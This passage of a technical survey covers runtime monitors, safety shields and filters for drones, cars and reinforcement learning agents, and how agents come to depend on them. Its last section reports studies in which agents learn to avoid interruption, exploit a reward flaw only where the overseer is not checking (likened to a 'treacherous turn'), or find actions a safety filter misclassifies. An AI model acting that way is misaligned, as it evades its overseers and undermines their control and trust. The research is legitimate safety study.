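Engineers then need to prove only these conditions for their own drone. In one example, a drone must keep its distance from the one ahead. While working on the proof, the team discovered that the time between checks must not exceed the difference between the drones' maximum and minimum speeds divided by the braking rate. For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the monitor must check at least every 2.5 seconds.

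### Verifying the monitor's code

A monitor's program may contain a bug even if its rule has been proved. Prebet and colleagues ran their fallback monitor as a Python program, without the guarantees of VeriPhy. That tool generates monitor code along with a proof that the code and its arithmetic are correct.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, CopilotVerifier, for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. Copilot translates a short specification into a C program. CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that this particular program does what the specification requires.

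The main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C. The five stored values all start at 19.5. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the heating goes off. The next reading, 5.9, lowers the average to 20.5, so the thermostat does nothing.

The specification describes an endless stream of temperatures, while the C program reuses five places in memory. CopilotVerifier proves that the two start with the same values. It then proves that if they agree before any step, they agree after it and send the same commands. Together, these proofs cover runs of any length. The proof for a step of the thermostat has 44 parts, 30 of which only confirm that the program never reads or writes outside its five places.

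The tool found several bugs in Copilot itself. For example, the C code for a function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero instead of the 0 required by the specification. Scott and colleagues have also used the tool on monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof still assumes that the C compiler and the tool's model of how C programs behave are correct. By default, it shows that the program performs the same floating-point calculations as the specification in the same order, but it does not analyse rounding errors. A proof in KeYmaera X uses exact numbers, so rounding could cause the monitor to accept a decision that the exact rule narrowly forbids. CopilotVerifier also does not check the user-written functions that respond to the monitor's commands. For a monitor that constrains its target,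 the proof therefore covers the decision to switch controllers but not the code that carries out the switch.

### Comparing the model with the real system

Nobody can prove the third claim by mathematics alone, because it concerns how a physical system or a large existing program behaves. Even the highway simulator differed from the model. In 221 of the second network's simulations, the car crashed despite making an emergency stop, which the proof had shown to be safe. Prebet and colleagues found that these crashes happened because the simulator moves the cars in small jumps rather than continuously. The crashes disappeared with smaller jumps.

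ModelPlex can also derive a formula that checks whether the observed motion fits the model. If the example car is at 4 m and moves at −6 m/s for half a second, it should then be at 1 m. A reading of 0.4 m would show that the model was wrong, but only after the car had moved too far. Justified Speculative Control normally applies its safety check only while the observations fit the model. The highway simulator matched the model so poorly that this condition would have disabled the monitor almost everywhere, so the researchers relaxed the condition.

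In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) checked Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, against a proved model. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle reaches points along a planned path to within a chosen accuracy, then recorded Autoware's steering and acceleration in two simulators and checked whether they met the model's assumptions. The software reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These figures connect the proof to the recorded runs, and they would need checking again on a real vehicle or an unfamiliar road.

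### Safety certificates that are neural networks

The highway rule was simple enough for people to write as a formula. For more complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to mark out the safe region. This network represents a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state. In the version used by Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, a valid certificate meets three conditions:

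- *B* is zero or more in every starting state.
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is zero or more, it may fall only at a limited rate, and this limit shrinks to nothing as *B* approaches zero.

The system therefore starts on the safe side of zero and can never cross it. For the example car, one could choose *B* = *p* and let *B* fall at a rate of at most *B* per second. The car could then approach zero at up to 4 m/s when it is 4 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away, so it would keep slowing down and never reach zero.

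Training penalises a network for breaking these conditions at sampled states, but it may still break them elsewhere. Checking every state becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. If each of six variables needs 100 values, a complete grid has a trillion points, while a single path through it might need only 100. Henzinger and colleagues tried to verify certificates for a satellite approaching another in orbit. Checking a network with two layers of eight neurons took 50 seconds, but the check of one with eight layers of 16 neurons hadn't finished after two hours.

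Their monitor instead checks the certificate while the satellite is flying, and only for states the satellite could soon reach. At each step, it calculates those states from the limits on the satellite's thrust. If the certificate breaks a condition at any of them, the monitor can trigger a fallback. The result of each check arrives one step late and has to cover the time until the next result. If the steps are 0.1 seconds apart and the fallback needs five seconds' warning, each check must look 5.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. In the tests, a check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

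For the certificate that the two-hour check could not verify, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when looking four seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A violation means only that the certificate is wrong somewhere nearby, so many of these satellites may have been in no danger. Near the edge of the certified region, the checks take longer and the fallback may have too little time to act.

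### Testing a certificate without a model

Henzinger and colleagues need a model of the satellite to predict where it could go. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use only the states the system visits, and they allow for random disturbances. Their certificates reverse the scale, so a low *B* is safe. *B* must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it must not rise from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, a system that starts at *B* = 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying safe forever.

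The monitor tests whether *B* stays level or falls on average. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that *B* will rise. Each step multiplies the money by 1 + *λ* × (change in *B*), where *λ* is a stake chosen before the change is known. With a stake of 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the money by 1.1, and a fall from 0.12 to 0.10 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor raises the stake after a run of increases and stops betting when *B* has been falling recently.

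If the certificate is valid, these bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units. The 5% limit covers the whole run, so the operator can check the result after every step and stop at any time. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated at each of 400 steps, would have many chances to give a false alarm. The monitor's limit applies to each run separately, so 100 runs could produce about five false alarms.

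In simulations with a valid certificate, the false alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any of 1,000 starting states. With an invalid certificate for another system, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 79% of starting states.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed alarms. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor checks for evidence against the certificate and does not predict danger. A system can leave the safe region without an alarm, either because the certificate allowed for some risk or because it left too quickly.

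### Stopping the system and updating it

Cao and colleagues tested letting an alarm stop the system and, separately, using the recorded runs to update it. One test used a simulated system whose certificate was invalid from the start. The other used a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand.

| | Original system | Stopped at alarm | After update |
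|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system: runs that became unsafe | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
| Robot arm: runs that became unsafe | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Robot arm: tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

Stopping at the alarm prevented about half of the unsafe runs in the simulated system and about three quarters of those with the robot arm. Stopping could not help the arm complete more tasks, because a stopped arm cannot finish its task. In some runs the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. To get earlier alarms for the arm, the researchers had lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. No run without a fault triggered an alarm.

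The improvement in the last column comes from changing the system itself. For the simulated system, Cao and colleagues retrained the controller and the certificate together, and for the arm they corrected the pretrained model's output. The updated arm was tested on the same faults and starting positions, so its results don't show how it would perform on new ones. The limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that an update makes the controller safer.

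A monitor that never intervenes can still help improve a controller by identifying states for retraining. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) monitored a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others and retrained its controller on the states that raised a warning. When only actual safety violations counted as warnings, the share of time the drone spent in safe states rose from 93.99% to 96.61%. When certificate violations counted too, it rose to 99.13%, although the retraining used fewer states (548 instead of 878). These states were probably more useful because certificate violations can reveal a bad course before a collision. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that a retrained controller is safe, or even better than the original.

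### When measurements may be false

Every check in this section uses measurements of the system's state. If the example car is at 4 m but its sensor reads 10 m, the monitor will allow a speed of −15 m/s, and the car will pass 0 m before the next decision.

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition if someone may have falsified some of the measurements. The monitored system is a learned controller that balances the load between cells in a mobile phone network, where many of the measurements come from users' phones. Engineers can estimate the rate of random errors and allow for it, but they can't do this for deliberate errors.

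If two sensors measure the same quantity and one may be false, you can't tell from a disagreement which to believe, but with a third sensor, the two that agree must be right. Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for a linear model with noise-free measurements and no delay. Suppose up to *q* measurements may be false, and the monitor must never interrupt the controller while the system is well within its limits. The monitor can then guarantee safety only if removing any 2*q* measurements would still leave enough to determine whether the system is safe. The number is 2*q* because two conflicting accounts of the system could both fit the data, each with a different set of *q* false measurements. If the measurements are noisy, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

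The monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the whole state. In Al-Eryani's six-cell example, the monitor could tolerate one false measurement if safety depended on the load in every cell, two if safety depended on the load in a single cell, and three if it depended only on the total load. When three measurements came from equipment that outsiders could not influence, the monitor could tolerate false values in all six of the others.

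If there are too few reliable measurements, the monitor can still be safe by considering every state that fits them and switching to the fallback if any of them is too close to the boundary. However, it will sometimes interrupt a controller whose action was safe. Suppose the measurements show only that the example car is somewhere between 3 and 5 m. The monitor has to assume 3 m and reject a speed of −7 m/s, even if the car is really at 4 m and would have stopped half a metre short of zero.

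## Reinforcement learning agents trained behind a shield

Most of the monitors described so far constrain a controller that has finished training, but in reinforcement learning the training can also be dangerous. The *agent*, the program that learns, observes the state at each step, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward in total. It learns that an action is bad by trying it, which is harmless in a video game but not when the agent controls a robot arm in a factory.

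*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed placing a shield between the agent and its environment from the first step of training. This prevents accidents during training, but it also changes what the agent experiences and therefore what it learns.

### Computing a shield

Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and shuts an inlet valve, and must learn which water levels use the least energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or fill up completely. The valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

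Computing the shield takes four steps:

1. Write the safety requirement as an *automaton*, a set of situations with arrows showing which situation follows each event. For the valve rule, the automaton records whether the valve is open and how much longer it must stay that way. One extra situation means that the agent has broken the rule.
2. Combine this automaton with a model of how the water level can change. The model can be crude. It needs the limits on the flows but nothing about energy, which has no bearing on safety.
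3. Treat the result as a game. The agent picks valve positions and the environment picks any flows within the limits. A solver marks every situation where the agent has already lost, then every situation where each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. Permit exactly those actions that cannot lead to a marked situation.

An empty tank is lost. So is a tank with 1 litre if the valve must stay shut for another second, because that litre may flow out. By the same reasoning, 2 litres are too few with two seconds to go, and 3 litres with three. The agent therefore must not shut the valve at 3 litres. At 4 litres it may, because at least 1 litre will remain when the valve can open again, and from then on the inflow at least matches the outflow. Near the top, the danger is that 2 litres arrive every second while nobody draws any water:

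| Level | Agent's choice | Worst level after three seconds | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 litres | Shut the valve | 0 litres | No |
| 4 litres | Shut the valve | 1 litre | Yes |
| 93 litres | Open the valve | 99 litres | Yes |
| 94 litres | Open the valve | 100 litres | No |

The game has 602 situations, and computing the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is sound and interferes as little as possible, since it forbids an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable. Both proofs depend on the model. The solver counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so that the shield does not have to guard against events assumed to be impossible. The guarantees would therefore not hold if a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second.

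When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no completely safe action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) therefore calculate each action's risk, which is the probability that a violation eventually occurs if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield permits actions up to a chosen level of risk. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky one.

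The experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With the shield's permitted risk set at either 1% or 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another world, an adversary patrols the route to the goal, and the shield allowed no risk even under the adversary's worst-case moves. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of five training runs. The method currently has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small environments.

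### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (*preemptive* shielding) or let the agent choose freely and replace the choice if it is unsafe (*post-posed* shielding).

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve is shut and the agent would like to open it. A preemptive shield offers only "keep shut". The agent takes that action and learns from the resulting reward, but learns nothing about what opening the valve would have done. With a post-posed shield, the agent proposes "open" and the shield executes "keep shut". Say the reward is −2. The agent records −2 for "keep shut", and its designers must decide what it should record for "open":

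- **The same reward, −2.** The agent then has no reason to prefer the safe action, and proposals to open the valve may become part of its final policy.
- **A penalty, say −10.** The agent learns to avoid the proposal without the tank ever overflowing, although nothing guarantees that it will unlearn every unsafe proposal.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training under both options. They do not consider the first option a problem, because the shield replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one.

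A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. If the agent ranks several actions, the post-posed shield executes the first safe one, and the agent learns about all the rejected ones at once. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only agents that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while the others settled on a worse one.

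The proof that ordinary learning algorithms still work behind a shield also requires the agent to see the shield's state. At 50 litres, "open" sometimes opens the valve and sometimes does nothing, depending on how recently the valve shut. An agent that sees only the water level cannot tell these cases apart.

### How dependence arises

The toy car from the first section shows why an agent may never learn to act safely without its monitor. When the car has two free squares ahead, the monitor replaces proposals of 2 and 3 with 0. These proposals therefore earn the same reward as a proposal of 0, so training does not discourage them. If someone removes the monitor, the car hits the wall.

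*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) examines the final policies of agents trained on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The shield calculates the risk of the next few moves during play, which avoids analysing every state in advance. Shielded agents did better during training in every experiment, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. Unshielded agents collide often and learn from the negative rewards, whereas a shield blocks the collisions that produce those rewards. Könighofer and colleagues expected a negative reward for each blocked action to solve this, but the agents that received one had the same problem.

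### Removing the monitor after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test of this problem in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They count an agent as dependent if it cannot behave safely and successfully without the monitor. To find out how often agents become dependent, they trained 880 of them in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds each, and tested them with the monitor on and off.

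One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The others were to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions. The docking spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that decreased as it approached.

The study used two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from actions chosen by its current policy, while SAC also reuses older experience and favours unfamiliar actions. The four types of monitor combined two ways of checking safety with two ways of intervening. To check safety, some used a safe region defined in advance, and others simulated the fallback controller to see whether it could still recover. To intervene, some handed control to the fallback, as in Simplex, and others changed the agent's command as little as possible.

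The following results are for PPO with a Simplex monitor that simulates its fallback:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

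Agents sometimes became dependent on the monitor, and the same set-up could produce dependence with some random seeds but not others. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries this risk. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out, as the 2D docking results show.

A success rate can also hide an agent's dependence on its monitor. PPO agents trained without a penalty, but with a Simplex monitor that used a predefined safe region, docked in 2D in 85% of runs with the monitor and 83% without it. But without the monitor they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps, while agents trained with the penalty did so on about one step in 565. The monitor had kept the first group within the limits during training but had given those agents no reason to learn to obey them. Training with the monitor did not cause these violations,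 since agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke the limits on about half of their steps.

Recording the monitor's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it harmed PPO the most. On the pendulum task, the monitor intervened on 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' finding that networks trained on replacement actions kept proposing unrecoverable ones. SAC agents trained the same way kept the pendulum up with or without the monitor, so the effect depends on the learning algorithm. The docking tasks provide little evidence about whether SAC agents depend on the monitor, because those agents rarely docked.

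The most effective method overall was to train without a monitor and penalise violations. This is possible in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. If the training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising the agent when the monitor intervenes. They found that Simplex monitors with a predefined safe region worked best for training, probably because these monitors intervene only at the last moment and so leave the agent more to explore.

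### How large the penalty should be

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the size of the penalty. Their simulated drone follows a figure of eight for five seconds, with a maximum score of 250. It must stay within a space 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would break the rules. A safety filter predicts the drone's motion and corrects unsafe commands as little as possible. In training, the agent loses reward in proportion to the square of each correction:

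| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the agents scored best behind the filter but could hardly fly the figure without it. A weight of 10 lowered the filtered score by only 1.6%, and on average the score no longer dropped when the filter was turned off. The unfiltered scores varied much more between runs, though, and a good score did not mean safe flight. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations, but every group of agents still broke the limits when the filter was off.

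In the first row, by contrast, agents trained without the filter lost about 10% of their score when the researchers added it. They had also broken the limits on 83% of their training steps, compared with 0.2% for agents trained with the filter.

### Training through a learned filter

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) trains one neural network to predict the worst harm that could follow each action, and uses it to train a second network as the filter. The filter keeps the predicted harm within limits while changing the agent's command as little as possible. The agent trains through this filter and receives reward only for the task, with no penalty when the filter corrects it.

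The justification for training behind a shield is a result about perfect filters, which leave every safe action alone and replace every unsafe one with a safe one. No agent behind such a filter can score higher than the best safe policy, and an agent can match that score because the filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged. Training through a perfect filter therefore does not lower the best score a safe agent can reach. But the result concerns only the executed actions. A policy that constantly proposes unsafe actions can reach the same score, so the result does not rule out agents that depend on the filter to behave safely.

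Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the filter works only with the agent it trained alongside. They fixed a finished filter and trained a new agent through it, here on a simulated car:

| Training | Reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and filter together | 19.2 | 100% |
| New agent through the fixed filter | 18.5 | 100% |
| Agent not trained through the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |

The filter transferred well, but only to a new agent that had also trained through it. The last row suggests that the agent also affects the filter. Zhang and colleagues think safety fell because an agent that does not adapt to the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the filter's training data and make a good filter harder to learn.

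FAITH kept a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints out of areas reserved for people in 99.95% of walking runs, compared with 80.37% for a policy with no filter, and retained 97% of the reward. When the researchers pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85.45% of runs with FAITH and 21.53% without a filter. After a hard push, the robot with FAITH would give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. Because the filter is learned, it has no formal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues did not test their trained agents with the filter off, so these results show that the agents and filter work together, but not how much the agents depend on the filter.

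### Shields that help an agent learn

In Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, the agent chooses both a command and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer intervals save communication but leave more time for things to go wrong. The shield predicts the next state. If it would be unsafe, the shield substitutes a fallback command with the shortest interval, and the agent receives a penalty. Removing both the shield and the penalty from training led to shorter average intervals:

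| System | Trained with shield | Trained without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor drone in 2D | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents without a shield also let the cart and the drone stray much further. A penalty alone did not work as well as the shield. When Haroon and colleagues used the same safety test only to penalize the reward, the intervals were 21 to 52% shorter than with the shield, and the drone was outside its safe range on 35% of steps.

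This experiment compares two kinds of training, so it does not measure the effect of removing a shield from a trained agent, but the override rates give some indication. The shield never overrode the SAC agents in normal tests, so removing it would have changed nothing in those tests.

How often an agent needs the shield can change with the conditions. One agent for the cart and pole needed it on almost no steps under normal conditions, but on 13.9% of steps when the masses were 30% lower than in training. The agent's average interval also fell by 37%. Training with varied masses removed this weakness.

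### When dependence matters

If the shield will always be present, one can judge the agent and shield as a single system. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this view, and their best combined score came from agents that were almost useless alone. A sound shield keeps the system safe whatever the agent proposes, so also training the agent to work without it may reduce performance without making the system safer. In their tests, even the agents that flew well without the shield broke the limits, so they still needed it.

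The case against relying on a shield is that real shields can fail. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action in one run out of 1,000, and the shield misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, about one run in a million ends in an accident. If another agent trained behind the same shield proposes one dangerous action in every run, the shield still catches 99.9% of them, but about one run in 1,000 ends in an accident.

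A shield may fail because the environment differs from its model or because it runs out of time. The Snake shield has no upper limit on its calculation time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. Developers may also plan to remove the shield, for example if it protects a robot during training but needs too much computation afterwards, and this plan fails if the agent has come to depend on it.

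Override counts can give an early warning that an agent relies on the shield, while the shield is still on. In the 2D docking tests with a predefined safe region, the monitor intervened on about 242 of 349 steps for PPO agents trained without a penalty, and on about one step in 656 for agents trained with one. The second group could do without the monitor in those conditions. Developers still have to run the agent in conditions that the tests leave out, such as with a lighter cart, preferably in a simulator with the shield off.

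## How different learning algorithms respond to an overseer's overrides

Two agents trained on the same task under the same overseer can respond differently to interruptions solely because their learning algorithms solve different equations. One keeps acting as if it were never interrupted, while the other learns to go where interruptions are rare.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one, as when a supervisor stops a robot. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns to do.

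Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 6. A supervisor stops it on half of its trips along the short route, and it earns nothing on those trips. The short route then averages 5 points, so a robot that learns from its total earnings will take the long one. The supervisor only wanted to stop the robot on certain trips, but has taught it to avoid being supervised.

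Orseau and Armstrong showed that this does not happen with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, but does happen with its close relative Sarsa unless Sarsa is modified. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to almost any kind of override.

### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less. The policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*. This description assumes that the agent executes the action it chooses.

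Langlois and Everitt's *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* drops that assumption. It adds an action-selection function, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. This separates the *virtual* policy that the agent chose from the *empirical* policy that the environment receives. In the toy car from the first section, the virtual policy produces *A* and the action-selection function turns it into *E*.

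In a simple case, a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the monitor forbids the first. The monitor sets that action's probability to zero and scales up the other two in proportion, so the actions are executed with probabilities of 0%, 60% and 40%.

The function can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action chosen in the current state. The model therefore covers an overseer who first runs the agent in a simulator, or one who tries to interpret a policy network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. It also covers changes not meant as oversight, such as a worn motor or errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip. This breadth is a problem because designers want an agent to accept an overseer's overrides but avoid damaging itself.

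### Two incentives to respond to a monitor

An *influence diagram* maps a decision problem, using squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for direct influence. Langlois and Everitt add the override rule *P*<sub>A</sub> to the diagram as a separate variable and ask whether a different rule would lead to a different policy.

The rule has an arrow to the policy, because the agent trains under it, and an arrow to each executed action. Adapting the policy to the rule can pay off only if the rule affects some reward along two paths, one that passes through the policy and one that bypasses it. The policy can then compensate for the rule's effect where the paths meet. There are two possibilities:

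- **The paths meet at the current action.** The agent can gain by changing its policy so that the rule doesn't override it. This may be harmless, as when an agent picks a permitted action to avoid an override, but it also covers a network whose structure only looks acceptable to the overseer. Langlois and Everitt call this an *adversarial policy incentive*.
- **The paths meet after the agent has affected a state.** The agent can gain by moving to situations where overrides matter less, like the robot on the long route. This is an *adversarial state incentive*.

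The robot can learn that one route yields more reward than the other without any concept of a supervisor, so the word "adversarial" does not imply hostility.

William Saunders and colleagues had already seen a policy incentive in practice. In *Trial without Error* (2018), they trained an agent with a learned filter that blocked bad actions, and the agent learned behaviour that the filter misclassified.

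### Three training objectives

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several training objectives lead to the same best policy, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives lead to different policies when the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose.

**Reward maximisation** means trying out whole policies and keeping those that earn the most. Evolution strategies do this by treating the environment as a black box and using only total reward, which already includes the effect of every override. The objective therefore creates both incentives. For the delivery robot, the long route is selected because it earns 6 points rather than 5.

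**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. The algorithm estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, which should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × the average, over possible next states *s*′, of the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *a*′ is any action available in the next state. The equation does not include the override rule. Once the robot is on the short route, its actions are "continue", worth 10, and "stop", worth 0. When the supervisor stops the robot, Q-learning records 0 points for "stop" and leaves its estimate for "continue" at 10. It values the short route by the best action available there, so it still chooses that route. Langlois and Everitt prove in general that a policy solves these equations exactly when it is the best policy for the same environment without overrides, and such a policy has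 neither incentive.

**Policy value** is the objective behind Sarsa. The algorithm estimates how well the current policy does, shifts the policy towards the better actions, and repeats. Its equation replaces the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) with the average value of the action that comes next. With overrides, "the action that comes next" is ambiguous:

- In the *virtual* form, it is the action that the policy would choose. The robot would choose "continue", so the short route is worth 10. The overrides drop out, as they do in Q-learning.
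- In the *empirical* form, it is the executed action. That is "continue" half the time and "stop" half the time, so the short route is worth 5 and the robot avoids it.

The empirical form accounts for overrides at later steps but calculates the value of the current action as if it were certain to be carried out. It therefore creates the incentive to change the situation but not to change the policy itself.

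| Objective | Algorithm | Value of the short route | Incentive to change the situation | Incentive to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 10 | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | 10 | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Yes | No |

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues observed that Sarsa responded to changes in its policy while Q-learning did not. They suspected that this was because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates the policy it is currently following, while Q-learning is off-policy. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it is on-policy but learns the same behaviour as Q-learning. An algorithm's response depends instead on whether its update equation includes the overrides.

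The empirical equations can also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and *γ* = 0.9. Action 1 earns 2 points and ends the task, action 2 loses 2 points and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 point and lets the agent choose again. The monitor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy would choose action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1 instead, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 points, so the agent should always choose it. But then the monitor intervenes, and action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points. The agent should then return to action 1, which makes action 3 the better choice again. No policy is stable, so an algorithm that follows these equations has no policy to converge to.

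### An overseer who tests the agent in simulation

Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy both take the long route in the delivery robot example, so it doesn't show how they differ. Langlois and Everitt separate them with their Simulation-Oversight environment, in which the overseer judges the agent by how it would behave in an imperfect simulation.

The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. To make sure that it experiences both, the environment sends it to the opposite place 10% of the time. There it can complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort:

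| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Nobody supervises the simulation. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and forces the agent to abort if the policy would choose "exploit" there. The supervisor wants the agent to choose reality and always complete the task, which earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points on average.

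None of the four algorithms learned it. Each produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, and the average rewards below follow from the payoffs:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (forced to abort) | 0.6 |
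| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value reality at 3 points because exploiting earns that much there when it isn't overridden. They therefore estimate that going to reality is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the simulation. But the supervisor catches these agents almost every time, and they keep losing 3 points without ever changing their behavior.

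Empirical Sarsa values reality at −3, the reward it receives there, so it chooses the simulation. It could do better by completing the task in both places. But when it compares actions in the simulation, the only difference it calculates is 1 point versus 0, because the equation leaves out how this choice affects the supervisor's check in reality.

The evolution strategy compares total rewards, which do include that effect. Its policy behaves properly where the supervisor looks and exploits the flaw where the stakes are higher. Langlois and Everitt compare this to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it is in a position to stop. The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the other algorithms to find this policy.

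Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa began with the behaviour the supervisor wanted because of how the program broke ties between equally valued actions. They earned close to 2 points at first, then learned policies that earned less. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce an agent that maximises its reward.

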